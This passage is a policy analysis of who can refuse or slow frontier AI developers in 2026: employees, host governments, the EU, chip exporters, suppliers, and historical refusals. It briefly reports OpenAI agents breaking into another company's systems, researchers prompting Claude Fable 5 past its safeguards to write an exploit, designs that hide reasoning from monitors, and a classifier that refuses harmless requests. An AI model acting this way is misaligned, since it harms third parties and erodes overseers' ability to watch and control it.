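Cooperation between staff at different companies could also get around a legal obstacle. Two people familiar with the matter told The New York Times that executives fear competition law forbids them to agree on a pause. Astral Codex Ten argues that courts are less strict about agreements between unions. In its example, OpenAI's managers order a "looped transformer," a design that does more of its reasoning internally and less in text that people can check. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could each refuse to build one if the other group did the same. Meta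 or a Chinese company could still build it, and the post acknowledges that an agreement made with management's tacit approval might be illegal.

### Dismissal and replacement

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, made public in October 2026, shows how vulnerable individual employees are. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside organization that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. The other two, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, also denied the company's account (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

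OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it never fired people for raising concerns. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' open letter described, but did not say what the breach was. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three denied in the letter that they were the source of a press report about designs that are harder to monitor. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, calls the reasons they were given weak and inconsistent, but also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the firings grew out of a leak investigation.

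Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, an employee considering speaking to an outside safety organization now has reason to worry. Wang had signed "Pacing the Frontier" and asked for "a real slowdown option" in her comment. A company of more than 10,000 people can easily absorb the loss of three. It could also replace a few hundred over time, especially if they worked on safety rather than training.

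A company can sometimes run an existing product with far fewer people. Elon Musk fired about 80 percent of Twitter's staff after buying the company in 2022, and the site stayed online. Frontier research is harder to continue with a much smaller staff because the work changes with every model. A strike would therefore probably do more to delay the next model than to interrupt sales of the current one.

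### Shares and moves to competitors

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in stages over several years. Someone who is granted $8 million of shares that vest evenly over four years gives up $6 million by leaving after one. Employees also have reason to worry that a long slowdown would reduce the value of the shares they keep.

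A competitor can offer a researcher new shares to replace the unvested ones lost by leaving. Unvested shares therefore discourage people from leaving the industry much more than from changing employers, which is the opposite of what someone hoping to slow AI would want. When a researcher moves from the leading developer to its nearest competitor, the leader may slow down while the competitor catches up. SignalFire's 2025 figures suggest that such moves can be lopsided, since OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI.

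Wealth can also make refusal easier. Before Anthropic listed its shares, employees had a strong reason to protect the company's value. Those who can now sell their shares may no longer need a salary, so some can afford to act on their fears. Employees whose shares have not vested will still lose money if they leave.

Wiblin argues that companies fear losing staff who conclude their employer is doing harm, and that this fear has already made the companies behave better. The fear gives employees influence even if they never strike. A company might hire outside evaluators or publish more information to keep its researchers from leaving, but it is much less likely to give up the model they were hired to build.

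### Automation of AI research

The laboratories are also trying to automate the work that makes their staff hard to replace. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, according to Axios. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern," by which it meant a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

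Joseph wrote beside his signature that models were doing more of his team's work each month, including designing and analyzing experiments. His colleague Alex Cloud said that he no longer wrote code and instead gave Claude general instructions.

The companies' figures don't show that they could do without these people. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude led, and both companies benefit when investors believe automation is close. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities.

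AI can write a large share of a company's code while saving only a modest amount of labor. Suppose coding once took 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI now does 80 percent of that work. The researcher saves 32 percent of the working week, so the company could do the same research with about a third fewer people. It could then withstand a strike by a third of its staff much better.

A company in a race is more likely to keep everyone and do more research. In this example, each person's output would rise by about 47 percent, so the company would lose more research with each departure than before. Automation could therefore strengthen the remaining staff's position for a time, particularly that of the few who direct many AI agents at once. Their leverage would fall sharply once AI systems could choose the experiments and correct their own mistakes. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers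 could start to become obsolete as early as 2027, which would leave little time to build an organization that could strike.

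## Host governments

A developer has more trouble getting around the government of the country it works in than replacing staff who walk out or building elsewhere when a town turns it away. That government can require a license, prohibit an activity, withhold exports, land or contracts, and overrule towns and utilities. Only its own courts and legislature can override it. It therefore comes closest to holding a veto by the five questions used earlier. The answers on legal authority and substitutes are doubtful, because officials may use only the powers that legislators gave them and a developer may find another country.

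### Powers in law and powers that need new legislation

No American agency has a general power to license or stop a training run. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump specified that he was not creating any authority to require licenses or advance approval for developing or distributing AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

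The existing powers concern exports and government purchases. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which goods and technologies need a license to leave the country. It normally publishes a rule and invites comments, but it can instead send one company a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

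Export law can also restrict who works with a technology inside a laboratory. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that a control on a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would bar employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents from access to them. Frontier developers depend heavily on foreign researchers, so the Commerce Department could probably use such a control to disrupt a training run without any new law, though it would be a clumsy method.

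| Power | Legal state | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| US export license | In force; courts have not settled whether it covers the use of a model over the internet | Chips and weights sent abroad; foreign staff |
| US supply-chain risk designation | In force under two statutes | Defense contracts |
| US Defense Production Act | In force; the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with it | Orders to supply the government |
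| EU restriction or recall of a model | Enforceable since August 2026 | Sales in the EU |
| US control of foreigners' remote access to American technology | The House passed a bill in January 2026 | Foreign customers |
| US license to train or release a model | Would need an act of Congress | All developers in the country |

China has gone further on releases. Since 2023, it has required companies to undergo a security assessment and register with regulators before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. This requirement also applies to offering a service, not to training a model.

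### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing power, his administration imposed a license requirement on a model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while selected partners used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own software. On June 12, Anthropic received an order to deny all foreign nationals access to both, including those among its own employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

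Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), whose script tested Fable 5 every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. The government had taken a leading commercial product off the world market in under five hours.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Amazon had little reason to cut Anthropic off, since it was both a shareholder and a supplier, but its findings gave the government grounds to act.

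The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the method made a cyber weapon workable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later tested other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but Commerce's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders have little evidence to compare with the company's tests.

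Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing capacity. These are large concessions over a suspension that lasted less than three weeks, and they show how much leverage a host government has. But the order did not stop development. Anthropic kept selling its other models, and its American staff could keep training new ones.

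A court might not have upheld the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from everywhere. A deemed export also requires a "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the weights. Commerce could argue that a foreign company might train its own model on enough of those answers (distillation). But under export rules, giving a foreigner in the US a finished program is not a deemed export, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct its source code. One company sued on June 23, and a week later the government lifted the controls, which removed much of the reason for a court to decide the question.

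### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, the US government had tried to make Anthropic less cautious. The company let the military use Claude for everything except mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Mondaq's *ICYMI* recounts that in late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to invoke the Defense Production Act, declaring Anthropic essential to national security, or to designate it a supply-chain risk. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is indispensable and the second that it is dangerous.

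After Anthropic refused to give way, Trump told federal agencies on February 27 to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors. If the government had enforced this ban literally, Anthropic would have lost most of its rented computing capacity, and probably its ability to train frontier models. A host government can force a developer's other suppliers to stop selling to it, even when they want to continue.

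The formal designations in March had a narrower legal basis, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures provisionally on March 26 and ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. She called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.
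- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. The majority accepted that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do things the Pentagon considered necessary. It held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

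The courts applied different statutes, so both rulings can stand. Their factual findings are harder to reconcile, since the appeals court found no causal connection between Anthropic's criticism and the designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Contractors may have to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though other federal agencies may still buy it.

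The direct cost to Anthropic has been small. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about a quarter of 1 percent of its annualized revenue as of late October, and investors oversubscribed its share sale in November. The appeals ruling could matter more to other developers, because the restrictions the Pentagon objected to are the kind careful developers build into their models. A company that wants military customers now has a reason to leave out some of those restrictions.

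### Europe's power over market access

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2, 2026. The Commission may ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for four months, too short a time to show how readily it will use them.

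The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission therefore cannot use this power to stop a training run, even one in the EU. It can only make the finished model less profitable. If a developer earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, losing that market would cost it more than the largest fine, but it would still have the other four-fifths to spend on training.

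Developers can also choose not to release a model in a particular jurisdiction. In 2024, Meta said it would not release its new multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU because it considered the rules unpredictable. It kept developing them for other markets. The European Commission has more leverage over a developer that could satisfy it with little effort, for example by running an extra safety test, than over one that would have to abandon a model.

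### American chips for China

The longest-running use of a host government's power is American control of chip exports to China. The United States says it wants to deny China's military advanced computing, but its policy has changed direction repeatedly. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to satisfy earlier limits, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Late that year, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200.

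In January 2026, Commerce replaced its presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case review. Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that Commerce defends the change by pointing to the extra security requirements for license applicants. Nvidia had argued that sales to China help American security. Critics doubt that officials examined the risks closely. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said the head of export controls had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

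Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved about 880,000 of the 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell to China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the approved chips would need about 1.2 gigawatts, more than Colossus 2 uses. Far fewer of them arrived. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts Nvidia's H200 sales to China at $2.4 billion in the three months to October. If each chip cost $30,000, that is about 80,000 chips, enough for a site about an eighth the size of Colossus 2. Nvidia has since stopped these shipments.

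The number was small partly because China's own government first blocked the imports and then licensed them case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. China wants its developers to buy Chinese chips, which now lead its market. So for a time both host governments withheld the same chips from Chinese developers, the United States for security and China to help its chip industry.

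Chinese companies had found two substitutes: designing their own chips for Samsung and TSMC to make, and renting American chips in data centers abroad. Since November 19, a US rule has required a license for advanced chips made for Chinese customers and for overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Samsung and TSMC then held back some shipments, and Moonshot, which develops Kimi, canceled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*, an aggregated report, adds that the US Commerce Department had already refused more than 1.1 million chips for ByteDance and Alibaba sites in Southeast Asia.

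### The American position in late 2026

The US government uses these powers against particular customers and products, but it wants American developers to build faster. It has offered them federal land and quicker permits, and prefers voluntary agreements to regulation. On September 29, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to have independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended and to keep those systems from hacking others, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised this approach as an alternative to regulation.

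US officials and the companies that signed the AI accord met on December 3 to set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists those dates. By December 31, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards for internal controls, and a committee of its board should aim to have reviewed compliance. None of these steps lets an official stop a release or a training run. Trump called the accord "morally binding," though the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against a company that misled customers about whether it was keeping its promises.

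The administration gives two main reasons for not going further. The first is competition with China. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the new Super Intelligence Force, has said that "the risk of not being first is high." He has rejected a pause, arguing that other countries would carry on. This is the asymmetry claim, although his government could do more than any other to slow development.

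The second reason is that existing law is enough. Clayton argues that consumer protection, product liability and federal prosecutors can deal with harm from AI, and he compares the policy to the early days of aviation, when the government promoted both flying and safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The comparison partly undermines his argument, because American regulators must certify a new airliner before it carries passengers. Liability also applies only after the harm, so it is little use against a catastrophe no company could pay for. His task force has 120 days from early October to review the risks and existing laws, so its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

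Anthropic is an unusual critic because it wants the government to have more power over it. In June, Amodei proposed that officials be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against political favoritism. Days later, Anthropic received the Fable 5 letter. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington intends to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set standards and a procedure. A formal licensing law would make a refusal easier to defend in court and would make it harder for officials to act within an afternoon on disputed evidence.

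### What an American halt would leave running

Suppose Congress did prohibit frontier training in the United States. Chinese developers would then set the pace once they caught up. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. If the gap is L months and Chinese developers advance at a fraction r of the frontier's old speed, they reach the halted American level after L/r months. After T months, provided they have caught up by then, the frontier is

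L + (1 − r)·T

months behind where it would have been. The table uses a gap of seven months.

| Chinese speed after the halt | Time to reach the American level | Frontier's delay after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the old frontier | 7 months | 7 months |
| Three-quarters | 9 months | 16 months |
| Half | 14 months | 25 months |
| A quarter | 28 months | 34 months |

How fast China could continue alone matters more than the size of the gap. A steady gap suggests that Chinese developers have been advancing as fast as American ones, but they have had help. They have rented American chips abroad, and Anthropic accuses several of them, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models. An American halt would eventually leave them with no newer American models to learn from. If Washington also enforced the November rule, they would have to rely mainly on inferior Chinese chips. But they would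 gain customers and perhaps researchers from the closed American laboratories, and Beijing might spend more once it saw a chance to lead.

A speed between half and three-quarters seems plausible, though nobody has measured it. After three years, that would mean a delay of roughly one and a half to two years. Clayton would object that China would be ahead by then, and on these assumptions he would be right. People who want a halt because they fear losing control of AI would reply that the extra time is worth having no matter who leads.

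### Whether a displaced developer could move

An American developer might try to keep working by moving abroad. The Gulf states look like the best hosts because they have money and energy. The Emirati fund MGX already invests in OpenAI, and a 5,000-megawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi would be five times as large as Colossus 2. But the Gulf states' best chips come from American designers, and the US government decides how fast they can add more. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for each of two companies, Abu Dhabi's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. At about 2.2 kilowatts per chip, the two allotments would use some 150 megawatts, about a sixth of Colossus 2's power. Later approvals may have raised the total.

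A developer that moved abroad would also need to take its models and its researchers. A frontier model's weights fit on a few disks, but the Commerce Department could require an export license for them overnight by letter, and violating export law can carry up to 20 years in prison. Researchers are free to emigrate, but many would not want to, and those who did would have to rebuild their work without the old weights. A new gigawatt-scale data center would take about two years to build. The developer could rent existing machines instead, but only in a country willing to defy Washington. The Gulf states rely on American military protection, and US talks with the Netherlands over ASML suggest that European allies would also give way under enough pressure.

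This protection against relocation weakens as chips accumulate abroad, since the US government cannot easily disable machines already running in Abu Dhabi. If the Commerce Department keeps approving sales, much more foreign capacity would be available during a halt in 2030 than during one in 2027. Selling chips to allies therefore strengthens American companies today but makes a later American refusal easier to get around.

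Smaller hosts have much less power. If Britain banned frontier training, Google DeepMind could move the work to its parent company's American data centers, and many of its London staff could follow or join a competitor. Britain would lose jobs and tax revenue, and frontier development might slow by a few months at most.

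## Why refusals are rarely made for AI safety

Chipmakers, investors, utilities, towns and governments have all refused AI developers something, but almost always because of money, national security, electricity bills or noise. Few have refused out of concern about AI safety. Most explanations for this are about either what an actor would lose by refusing or how likely a refusal is to achieve anything.

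### What a refusal has to be worth

Suppose a supplier would lose profit C by refusing a developer. The refusal has a probability p of changing the outcome, and the supplier puts a value V on the harm avoided if it does. Refusing is worthwhile only if pV is greater than C, or

V > C/p.

If the supplier would lose $10 billion and has a 5 percent chance of changing the outcome, V must exceed $200 billion.

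Even a successful refusal would probably delay AI rather than make it safe. Suppose a year's delay gives safety researchers time to lower the probability of a catastrophe by r, and the supplier values everything the catastrophe would destroy at H. Then V = rH, and H depends on whose losses the supplier counts. The table shows how large r must be for V to reach $200 billion if the catastrophe would kill everyone. The calculation uses $13 million per life, roughly the figure US agencies use when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

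| Whose losses the supplier counts | Value of what a catastrophe would destroy | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own, at a market value of $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 20 percentage points |
| The lives of a million shareholders | $13 trillion | 1.5 percentage points |
| The lives of 340 million Americans | $4,400 trillion | 0.0045 percentage points |

The most common explanation for why refusals are rare is that the refuser bears the whole loss while everyone shares the benefit. The table suggests that this matters a great deal, since a company that counts only its own market value needs a reduction in risk more than 4,000 times as large to justify refusing as a government that counts its citizens' lives does.

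In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at about 5 percent. If a year's delay removed a tenth of that risk, or half a percentage point, V would be $5 billion for the company in the first row, far below the $200 billion it needs, and about $22 trillion for the government in the last row. A chipmaker could therefore accept the median researcher's estimate and still find it profitable to sell, so convincing suppliers that AI is dangerous may not be enough to make them refuse.

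### Whether someone else would supply

A supplier with competitors also has a smaller p. Suppose a developer could buy from any of three suppliers, and two of them each independently have a 10 percent chance of refusing. The third supplier's refusal then makes a difference only 1 percent of the time, and V would have to exceed $1 trillion.

One explanation is that suppliers expect to be replaced if they refuse, a version of the common argument that someone else will build AI anyway. A single investor who refused to fund Anthropic would clearly be replaced, since the company's share sale attracted nearly seven times the orders it needed. But ASML and TSMC haven't refused on safety grounds either, even though their customers could not replace them for years, so the expectation of being replaced can't be the whole explanation.

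The argument also tends to overlook the time it takes to replace a supplier. If a supplier refuses to sell and the customer needs a year to find another, the refusal delays the customer by up to a year. The expectation that others will sell can also be self-fulfilling. If three suppliers would all prefer to stop, but each sells because it expects the other two to sell, the developer still gets its full supply.

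A stronger version of the argument is that refusing makes things worse, because a less careful person will do the work. The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a case in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job developing them. If he declines, the laboratory will hire someone more enthusiastic. Williams thought that someone who weighed only the consequences would conclude that George should accept, and would miss why George's own actions matter to him.

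Anthropic's founders reasoned much as George's advisers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says they believed that a careful company could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist. This reasoning is less useful to a supplier such as an electric utility, because a careful utility delivers the same electricity as a careless one, whereas a careful developer may build a safer model.

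### Why nobody wants to be first

The first supplier to refuse loses money whether or not anyone follows. It could avoid losing money on a refusal that no one joins by promising to refuse only if the others do. In the example with three suppliers, suppose that a refusal by all three would certainly stop the developer. Refusing unconditionally is worthwhile for a supplier only if V exceeds $1 trillion, because the $10 billion it loses is nearly always wasted. With a conditional promise, it loses the $10 billion only if all three refuse, so V has to exceed only $10 billion.

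OpenAI has complained of the same problem. InfoCom reports that the company cited its pause in training as an example of a choice it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

A supplier risks little by promising to refuse if others do too, and suppliers could have made such promises years ago. No group of chipmakers, cloud providers or investors is known to have proposed one for the sake of AI safety. Fear of going first therefore explains little about why suppliers rarely refuse, unless something also stops them from acting together.

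### Competition law

Competition law might be that obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing law protects joint research, but only partially, according to the firm.

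Good intentions are a weak defense against antitrust charges. In 1978, the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that a group may not justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. European law can be just as strict. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

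Companies that appear to coordinate on slowing AI risk being sued. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other paying customers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI, which reduced the value of the subscriptions, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their complaint relies largely on the companies' leaders publicly endorsing Amodei's first essay on the day he published it, and also cites "Pacing the Frontier," the employees' statement. American courts normally want evidence of an actual agreement, and public support for an idea is weak evidence of one. But a company may have to spend years in court to establish that.

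The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Suppliers have similar freedom because American law has long let sellers generally choose their customers, though monopolists have somewhat less freedom to do so. Competition law therefore helps explain why companies don't refuse jointly, but it is a poor excuse for a company that doesn't refuse on its own.

Companies can also ask the government to restrain all of them, because American law largely protects joint lobbying. Amodei wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging," an attempt to keep out new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin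 Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. An exemption limited to safety standards that an official approves in advance would be harder to attack on those grounds.

### Legal mandates and missing information

Some of the actors that AI developers depend on have no legal power to refuse them over AI risk. A utility has to serve customers who accept its terms, and a zoning board has to judge a building by the zoning code. This convincingly explains why neither refuses for safety reasons, but it is a much weaker explanation for chipmakers and banks, which can usually turn down new business for any lawful reason.

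American courts give company directors wide discretion over business decisions, and a board could reasonably conclude that helping to cause a disaster would be bad for the company. Directors still sometimes say they owe their shareholders a profit, and Holland & Knight lists such duties among the legal risks of agreeing to slow down. But directors may worry less about losing a lawsuit than about being removed from their jobs.

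Suppliers may also be unable to tell which uses of their product are dangerous. An electricity meter doesn't distinguish a training run from video streaming, and a chipmaker may not know what its customer will train. By the autumn of 2026, however, the largest suppliers and investors could learn of the danger without looking inside a data center. OpenAI had admitted that its agents broke into another company's systems. Anthropic had warned in its IPO filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors still ordered far more shares than Anthropic was selling.

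A supplier that wanted more information could ask for it as a condition of sale. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic, so a cloud provider could insist on seeing their findings before it renewed a contract. No cloud provider is known to have done so, which suggests that lack of interest is at least as important a reason for the rarity of refusals as lack of information.

### Disbelief and the value of progress

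Many people who could refuse think the risk is small or worth taking. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. In his second essay, Amodei himself calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might build it first, because its benefits are great, and because he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

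In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei never explains why he holds his view or how he would find out if he were wrong. He also asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included every country. This is a good question because it separates people who are only afraid to stop first, and would stop if the coordination problem were solved, from those who would continue even if everyone else stopped.

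Belief probably matters more for governments than for companies, because governments have a reason to count everyone's losses. But a government that halts frontier AI faces a much larger cost than a single supplier does. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Suppose a halt cost the country $10 trillion and had a 50 percent chance of delaying AI by a year. The halt would be worth its cost only if V exceeded $20 trillion, which is just below the $22 trillion calculated above.

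At that point, the answer depends on modest disagreements about risk. An official who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent instead of 5 would arrive at about $4 trillion and reject the halt. One who puts it at 20 percent would arrive at about $88 trillion and strongly favor it. If AI would soon save 100,000 Americans a year through better medicine, delaying that by a year would add another $1.3 trillion to the cost of the halt.

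These figures leave out foreigners and future generations. Counting their lives would strengthen the case for a halt. The figures also depend on the assumption that a year's delay would remove a tenth of the risk, and nobody has good evidence for any particular number.

### Threats that are worth more as a bargain

A supplier that could stop a developer may do better by asking for something in return for cooperating. If the developer offers a payment B, the supplier will refuse only when the expected benefit of refusing, pV, exceeds the cost C plus B. Suppose a refusal is worth $1 billion more to the supplier than it costs, and the developer would lose $3 billion from it. Any payment between $1 billion and $3 billion leaves both better off. The risk to everyone else is unchanged, because nobody else took part in the bargain.

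A town can grant a permit in return for a new water plant or lower electricity bills. A national government can make a similar trade. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China on security grounds and later let Nvidia sell some of them in return for a share of the proceeds.

A threat to withhold cooperation could also lead a developer to adopt safety measures. After the US Commerce Department made Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June 2026, the company improved its safeguards and promised officials earlier access to new models. But suppliers bargain for what they want, and most suppliers and towns haven't asked for safety measures.

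### Three refusals that did happen

Companies, local officials and workers have refused to cooperate on moral or safety grounds in other industries. Three cases show what made refusal possible and how much of each refusal lasted.

#### Execution drugs

In January 2011, the American company Hospira stopped making sodium thiopental, an anesthetic that US states used in executions. Hospira had planned to make the drug in Italy, but the authorities there wanted a guarantee that none of it would be used in executions, and Hospira decided it could not give one. The states switched to another drug, pentobarbital. That July, its Danish manufacturer, Lundbeck, began selling it only through a distributor that screened buyers, to keep it from prisons. The European Union restricted exports of such drugs in December, and Pfizer tightened its own controls in 2016.

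Supplying executions brought these companies almost no revenue, and being known for it could damage the rest of their business, so C in the payoff condition was tiny and possibly negative.

The states looked for substitutes. Some bought thiopental from a London wholesaler that shared its address with a driving school. Others had pharmacies mix pentobarbital to order and passed laws to conceal the pharmacies' names. Several switched to midazolam, a sedative poorly suited to executions, and some of the executions that used it went badly wrong. Alabama executed a man with nitrogen gas in 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025.

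The refusals delayed many executions but didn't end the practice. The number of executions fell from 43 in 2011 to 20 in 2016, partly because of the shortage but also because of court rulings and a long decline in death sentences. It was back above 40 by 2025. South Carolina, which couldn't get the drugs, carried out no executions for 13 years.

#### The Shoreham nuclear plant

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) built a nuclear plant at Shoreham, in Suffolk County, New York. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, federal rules required an emergency plan for the area around each plant, and regulators expected local government to take part. In February 1983, Suffolk's legislature voted 15 to 1 that the county could not be evacuated safely, and refused to adopt a plan. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

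LILCO proposed to run an evacuation with its own employees, but state courts held that a private company had no authority to direct traffic or perform other police functions. The federal government then tried to override the refusal. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that it could assume, when judging a utility's plan, that local officials would help in a real emergency. The commission approved full operation of Shoreham in April 1989.

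By then LILCO had spent over $5 billion on Shoreham, was close to bankruptcy, and had agreed to sell the plant to the state for $1 in return for higher electricity rates. The plant never operated commercially, and electricity customers on Long Island paid for it for decades.

The commission used the same override to license the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire in 1990, although Massachusetts, just across the border, had refused to help plan an evacuation. Suffolk succeeded because it held out for six years against a company that was running out of money, and its legal position alone would probably have failed.

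#### The Sydney green bans

In 1971, a group of women in the Sydney suburb of Hunters Hill asked the New South Wales branch of the Builders Labourers' Federation to protect Kelly's Bush, a piece of waterside bushland where a company wanted to build houses. The union asked them to show local support, and several hundred people came to a public meeting. The union then banned its members from working on the project. When the company considered using non-union labor, workers on one of its office buildings threatened to leave it unfinished.

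The union went on to impose more than 40 of these "green bans," which held up projects worth about A$3 billion. Sydney was in a construction boom, so labor was scarce and members could find other work. They had also won trust by refusing jobs only where residents had asked for help.

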